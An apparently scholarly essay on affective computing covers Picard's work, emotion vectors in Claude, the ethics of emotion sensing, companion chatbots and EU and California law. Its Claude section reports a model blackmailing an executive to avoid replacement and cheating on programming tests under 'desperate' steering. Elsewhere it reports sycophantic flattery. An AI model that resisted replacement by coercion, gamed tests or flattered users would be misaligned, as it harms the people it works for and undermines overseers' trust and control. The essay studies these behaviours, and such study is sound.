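An engineer can test a machine for three of these. Anyone can see whether it appears emotional. It generates emotion at several levels if it has both fast and slow processes that respond to what matters to it, and interaction shows up as changes in what it remembers or chooses. Breazeal's warning system would be a small step toward both multi-level generation and interaction. Experience has no comparable test, because any behavior or mechanism we might take as a sign of feeling could conceivably occur without it. A machine can therefore pass a checklist of the other three without feeling anything.

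Picard allows that a machine might have an emotion system but no real feelings. Her 2003 paper ends by suggesting that designers might build machines that "have" emotions, at least in the ways that help with intelligent interaction and decision-making. She expresses doubt about machine feelings but doesn't claim to have proved them impossible.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

The best evidence on what emotions, if any, a present-day system has comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers wanted to know whether some pattern in these numbers stood for each emotion.

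They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, and told it never to name the emotion. They then averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. If $\bar h_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the "emotion vector" is

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

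They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional dialogues. What remains is whatever sets, say, desperate stories apart from the others.

The vectors respond to meaning. When a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, the "terrified" vector is more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000. The vectors differ mainly along two dimensions, which correlate with people's ratings of valence (0.81) and arousal (0.66).

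Such patterns are less impressive than they sound, because simple word vectors can produce them too. These vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used them to repeat the exercise with 12 emotions and a new set of stories. No network read the text, yet a story about the right emotion outscored a story about another one 84% to 88% of the time. Stories about grief share vocabulary, even if none of them uses the word "grief".

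The stronger evidence is causal, and Barenholtz leaves it out of the comparison. Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion vector to the model's activations, a technique called steering, to see what changed. In one test, the model repeatedly chose between two of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into chess-style ratings. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

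Another test put the model in charge of a fictional company's email. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22% of trials. A small push toward "desperate" raised this to 72%, and an equally small push toward "calm" lowered it to 0%. Because the two pushes had opposite effects, disruption of the network alone can't explain the results. The difference between good and bad moods doesn't fully explain them either, since pushes toward "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail.

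The researchers also set programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. As they steered the model from strongly against "desperate" to strongly toward it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example with "desperate" turned up, the model cheated but its text showed no sign of emotion. This differs from the smiling Macintosh, which displayed emotion it didn't have, because something that works a little like an emotion was influencing the model's behavior.

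The study also has a modern counterpart to the paperclip. When a user wrote that a dead grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights, the "loving" vector was strongly active at the start of the reply, where the model warmly acknowledged the experience, and less active where it gently pushed back by describing how good brains are at finding patterns. Steering toward positive emotions made the model more inclined to flatter and agree, and steering away from them made it harsh. The model easily sounds kind, but it still faces Picard's problem of expressing emotion appropriately.

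### Is that having an emotion?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the "functional emotions" they found do not imply any subjective experience. Their results support this caution. The same vectors become active for the emotions of the user, characters in stories and the assistant that the model plays, so an active "terrified" vector doesn't show that the model is terrified. The vectors also track whatever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading something cheerful. The researchers warn against making too much of this second difference, since a language model can look back at earlier text and may not need to maintain a state. A more basic problem is that steering shows what a representation does, while experience is the one component of emotion that isn't defined by what it does.

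Some psychologists think even the term "functional emotions" goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that an emotion temporarily reorganizes the whole system. In fear, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act. They see no such reorganization in Claude, only concepts that affect its output as any other part of the context would. They also find it odd to treat one consistent pattern per emotion as evidence of emotion, since brain studies find that human emotions vary so much from one occasion to the next. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise takes the evidence to be about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

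Goldenberg and Gross are right that the experiments did not show such a reorganization. But their claim that Claude's motivation doesn't shift is hard to reconcile with the steering results, in which the model changed which activities it preferred and how far it would go to avoid replacement. Researchers could measure whether its attention narrows. Goldenberg and Gross do not require a body or even conscious feeling. They point out that a threatened crowd can show collective fear although no single body contains it, and they would be willing to credit a language model with emotions if it showed sustained changes of this kind. In Picard's terms, they are asking for better evidence of mind-body interaction, and even that would not settle whether the model has experiences.

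The philosopher David Chalmers made a well-known argument that machines could feel. If surgeons replaced a grieving woman's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that responded to every signal exactly as the originals did, her behavior would not change, and she would still say she was sad. If her grief faded along the way, she would be completely wrong about her own feelings while thinking as clearly as ever, which Chalmers finds implausible. He concludes that she would still feel grief once her brain was a machine.

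Some theorists hold that emotions come from bodily states. Damasio, for example, argues that feelings are how a brain registers the condition of the body it has to keep alive. A language model has no body to keep alive, so on this view it has nothing to feel, however well it represents the idea of fear.

Both arguments could be correct. The woman with the electronic brain still has a heart and lungs, so her case doesn't show that feeling is possible without a body. It also supports the possibility of feelings only in a machine that closely copies the brain's organization, and nobody built language models to do that. The argument from the body is stronger against a language model than against a robot that has to protect itself. If Damasio is right, a much later successor to Breazeal's robot would therefore be a better candidate for feelings than Claude.

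## Is it ethical for machines to read and influence emotions?

Criticism 5 combines the moral claim that it is wrong for computers to detect or manipulate anything as private as emotion with the prediction that users will reject computers that do. Either could be true without the other, since people sometimes reject harmless things and accept harmful ones.

Picard answers the moral claim with the example of an angry boss. If your boss yells at you, he clearly wants you to notice that he is angry, and there is nothing wrong with noticing or with calming him down by telling him something he didn't know. People also often change emotions on purpose. They play music to cheer up a friend, or exercise to cheer themselves up, and most of us approve. Picard allows that the answer might be different if you detected the boss's anger secretly and had "nefarious purposes" in trying to change it.

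Picard concedes that people and machines can both misuse these abilities. Affective machines might mislead customers, violate privacy norms or "assuage productive emotional states". The last of these could help a manufacturer avoid fixing a faulty product, because a sympathetic program could soothe the anger that makes people complain or return it. The longer playing times in Klein's experiment make this a realistic worry. For more on these misuses, Picard refers readers to her 1997 book and to Picard and Klein (2002), *Computers that recognise and respond to user emotion*, which discusses prototypes that offer support to frustrated users.

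### When the boss reads the worker

Picard's example of the angry boss is enough to refute the claim that every attempt to detect emotion is wrong. But it is a poor guide to the systems that worry people most, such as those employers use to monitor staff, because in her example the weaker person reads the stronger one. A boss who learns of a worker's mood can deny her a promotion, while a worker who notices the boss's mood can do little more than avoid him. The boss also chose to yell, whereas a sensor may pick up a racing heart that its wearer is trying to hide. And a computer can monitor a whole office all day and keep the record for years, long after a colleague's impression would have faded.

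Sensors can also reveal more than people expect when they agree to wear them, for example to let an employer count their steps. In Singularity Radio's *AI & Engineering Emotion*, Picard said her lab had found that the motion sensor in a phone or smartwatch can pick up the heartbeat and breathing of a person holding still, in a pattern distinctive enough to identify that person.

Picard's two conditions, secrecy and bad purposes, don't cover everything that can go wrong. Suppose a call center tells its staff that software will listen for irritation in their voices, and uses the results to offer them breaks. The company hides nothing and means well, but an employee who dislikes the arrangement may have no way to refuse except to resign. The harm is greater when the software is wrong. Faces are an unreliable guide to anger, and IEEE EMBS cites research in which facial recognition software rated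 Black faces as showing more negative emotion than white faces, regardless of expression.

### An experiment on consent

According to ACM, Picard's group has always opposed reading people's emotional states without their consent. The MIT Media Lab's *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments* lists privacy, autonomy and informed consent among its near-term concerns. By 2004, the US defense research agency DARPA had asked for proposals for a system to recognize emotional states and detect criminal intent, emphasizing methods that worked without people's knowledge or consent.

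That year, in *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, Reynolds and Picard chose contractualism as an ethical theory that designers could use. It holds that moral principles must be ones we can justify to each person they affect. A designer decides which emotions a system recognizes, who sees the results and how those people use them. Reynolds and Picard treat these decisions as contract terms that the designer should disclose and the user may refuse.

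They then tested whether an explicit contract makes a difference. After two pilot studies with design problems, they posted a questionnaire on the web and received 125 responses, 64 of them complete. Each participant read four scenarios, one each for joy, anger, sadness and excitement, in which a computer detected the emotion and sent it to a website that recommended music or news. In one scenario, a camera watched the user's face while a pressure-sensitive mouse measured muscle tension. The scenarios came with a contract for 31 of the participants and without one for the other 33. The contract stated that the data was anonymous, that the website would use it only for recommendations, and that only the website's users could access it.

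Participants rated their privacy from 1 ("completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"). The average was 2.6 without a contract and 3.4 with one, still below the midpoint of 4. The contract made no significant difference to whether people said they would use the system.

The result is weaker than it looks, partly because the contract group also had to imagine using the system for a month and finding that it behaved exactly as promised. Real privacy policies come with no such assurance, so the experiment shows the effect of a promise that people know the company has kept. The published significance test also appears to treat the 256 answers, four from each participant, as if they came from 256 people. One person's answers tend to be similar, so the evidence is less certain than the test indicates.

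Contractualism is also harder to apply to the workplace, because Reynolds and Picard assume that users enter the bargain free to accept or refuse the technology. Someone who needs a job is much less free to refuse it than someone choosing a music website.

### Users did not reject it

The prediction in criticism 5 has proved mostly wrong. Pillay (2026), in *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’*, reports that two-thirds of people who regularly use AI turn to it at least once a month for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal issues. The figure comes from data the Collective Intelligence Project gathered in 70 countries. Many people also said they trust their chatbots more than their elected representatives, their faith leaders or the companies that build AI.

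These people decide when to talk to a chatbot and what to tell it, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would feel about what critics object to, such as a camera that studied their faces at work.

Even with chatbots, users' acceptance doesn't settle whether the technology is ethical. Someone with nobody else to talk to may accept terms she would otherwise refuse. Users can't see what a company does with their secrets, and those who trust the chatbot more than its maker are still giving their secrets to the maker. People may also like a product for the same feature that makes it bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models after widespread criticism that it flattered users too much. When the company retired the model in February 2026, some users were distraught.

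### Do companion chatbots help or harm?

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, makes the case against machines that read and influence emotions in her book *Artificial Intimacy*. *Who we become when we talk to machines* (Dizikes, 2026) retells her interview with "Brian", a financial consultant who keeps a chatbot with a woman's name open on one of his screens. A woman he had been seeing told him he was emotionally unavailable, and after they broke up he asked the chatbot whether she had a point. Turkle finds it extraordinary that he asked this of an object with no emotions.

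She argues that chatbots offer "pretend empathy", and that people who get used to it start to find others too demanding and not empathetic enough. She worries especially about children. The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy* quotes her warning that chatbots are mirrors rather than relationships, and that children who grow up with them won't learn to give as well as take. Teachers already tell her about students who seem unable to imagine themselves in another child's place.

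Turkle's interviews show how chatbots could displace people, but not how often this happens. Brian's case is also ambiguous, because his distance from other people may have led him to the chatbot rather than resulted from it. He had spent years travelling for work and had never married.

The best case for companion chatbots concerns people who have little human contact to lose. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom describes an 80-year-old with dementia whom nobody visits, partly because she is hard to talk to, but a chatbot would talk to her. Picard once took a similar position. In *Support for Human Emotional Needs in Human-Computer Interaction*, Klein, Picard and Riseberg wrote that technology should never replace contact between people but might "fill in gaps" when nobody else is able to help.

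A chatbot might improve human relationships. In an interview with The Gospel Coalition, a Christian organization, Picard recalled a man with a terrible marriage who learned kinder ways of handling things from a relational agent. He eventually stopped using it and practiced on his wife instead, and he said the marriage improved.

According to Harvard's Department of the History of Science (2026), half of the language-model users with an ongoing mental health issue in one recent survey had used a chatbot for mental health support. Three-quarters of those said that their mental health had improved, while nearly one in ten reported harm. Some of the people who improved might have done so anyway. The survey also doesn't show whether the harms were mostly bad advice that people ignored or included suicide attempts, which would make the harm figure much more worrying.

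A better source of evidence is an experiment that OpenAI and MIT researchers published in 2025, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* reports the experiment's best-known result, that heavy users were lonelier, more attached to the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned participants only to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants decided how long to talk beyond a short daily minimum, so the result may simply reflect that lonely people talk to chatbots more. The random assignment did show that conversations on personal topics made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, though personal conversations also tended to make people less dependent on the chatbot.

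Four weeks is also too short to test Turkle's main claim, about how people develop over years. Google DeepMind researchers, whom Pillay quotes, wrote in October 2025 that without rigorous long-term studies "we are still largely in the dark" about possible harms. Until such studies exist, it makes sense to treat Turkle's children and Bloom's patient differently, because the children are still learning how to have relationships and the patient has few that a chatbot could displace.

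### Formulas for empathy

Turkle also objects that a machine's empathy is fake. Picard had a similar worry while her group was building its first relational agent. A therapist who advised the project explained that she showed empathy by rephrasing what the patient had said and adding a word for the emotion. Picard was surprised that it was so formulaic, and asked whether it worked on therapists when they went to therapy themselves. The therapist said it did, even though she knew what her own therapist was doing.

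People can benefit from kind words even when they know the words follow a formula. This weakens the objection that simulated empathy is worthless, but a therapist also has a professional duty to the patient and can get help if the patient is in danger. Whose interests the words serve matters more than whether they follow a formula. Bickmore's exercise adviser told users that its abilities were limited, and it had a definite job. Picard says that later relational agents helped people for several months, for example during a pregnancy or after a hospital stay. A chatbot whose only purpose is companionship has no point at which its job is finished, and its maker has a reason to keep people using it.

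### The law in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal answer to criticism 5. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. The first, which is close to criticism 2, is that emotional expression varies too much for the systems to be reliable, and they may discriminate. The second is that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. This would still apply if the systems became accurate, and it explains why the ban makes no exception for workers who consent.

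Elsewhere the Act generally allows emotion recognition but regulates it. Since August 2026, anyone who uses such a system has had to tell the people exposed to it. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, which brings requirements such as risk management and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed those requirements to December 2027. A shop that analyzes its customers' emotions from their faces must therefore already tell them, but its system does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

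These rules exclude much of what chatbots do. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A chatbot that infers sadness from a typed message falls outside the definition, even though a long message about a divorce may reveal far more than a photograph. A separate ban on manipulative techniques can apply to chatbots, but only if the techniques cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

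California instead regulates the relationship between chatbots and their users. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. Operators also need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must, at least every three hours, remind the user that it isn't human and tell them to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

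The suicide procedure addresses the most serious harm. The three-hour reminder probably helps less, because a teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour at a time, several times a day, might never see it. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human also does little to help the many users who already know this but are still attached to it, as the participants in Bickmore's trial were.

### Picard's later views

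Picard has a commercial interest in these questions. In 2009 she co-founded Affectiva with Rana el Kaliouby to sell the group's emotion recognition technology, though MIT Technology Review reports that she is no longer involved day to day. She also co-founded and owns shares in Empatica, whose wristband detects certain epileptic seizures and alerts caregivers. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the wristband in 2019 for people aged six and over. It shows how useful these sensors can be when the wearer wants them, but Picard would lose money if laws restricted all sensing of the body.

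On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Picard said that fear of misuse had made her pull back from some of her own research. Her main example was China, where she feared that people could get into trouble for looking skeptical while watching a video of a political leader. After her group found a way to extract heart rate and breathing from video, it developed a way to insert false readings so that people could jam the technology. She said Affectiva had turned down money from customers who wanted to read people's emotions without their informed consent, and that its licenses restricted how buyers could use the software.

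Picard generally prefers less regulation, but in that interview she called for rules that would give people ownership of their data, protect emotion data like medical data when it can predict mental health, and extend the limits on lie detectors in hiring to emotion recognition. The last proposal is stricter than a consent requirement, because federal law forbids most private employers even to ask an applicant to take a lie-detector test. It would bring American law closer to the European ban. It would also address the weakness in her angry-boss example, since an applicant who needs the job can hardly refuse.

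She also suggested a "firewall" between systems that know a person's emotions and systems that sell things. She cited research by Jennifer Lerner, who found that people who are slightly sadder will pay more. A voice assistant that detected sadness in its owner's voice could therefore make more money by offering a product before offering comfort. The proposal has become more relevant since OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned after the announcement and warned that the company would have strong incentives to break its own rules.

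Picard has remained concerned about power over others. She told IEEE EMBS that her "biggest worry" is that people who mainly want to control others will use personal information to manipulate them and reduce their freedom. She gave Singularity Radio the example of a government that uses health and stress data to identify people it considers undesirable. She blames the people who misuse the technology more than the technology itself, but thinks its designers have a duty to make misuse as hard as possible.

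Picard's tone on companion chatbots has grown more critical. In 2019, when Fridman asked whether tools like Alexa could relieve loneliness, she answered "definitely" and compared them to an absorbing novel. She imagined groups of people and AIs in which each person could befriend more people than before. In the later Gospel Coalition interview, the host described a situation involving a lonely teenager, and she called the teenager's attachment to a chatbot perhaps the biggest red flag. She said that companies have investors to repay and earn more the longer they keep people talking. In February 2026 she told Pillay that "we may have a crisis on our hands", and that companies were not using the technology as its inventors had intended, to help people flourish.

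Her account of the financial incentives is a little too simple. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra hour of conversation, so it doesn't profit directly from long sessions, but it does profit when users cannot bear to cancel. A company that sells advertising also profits from the extra hours. Both have a reason to encourage attachment, whether or not it is good for the user.
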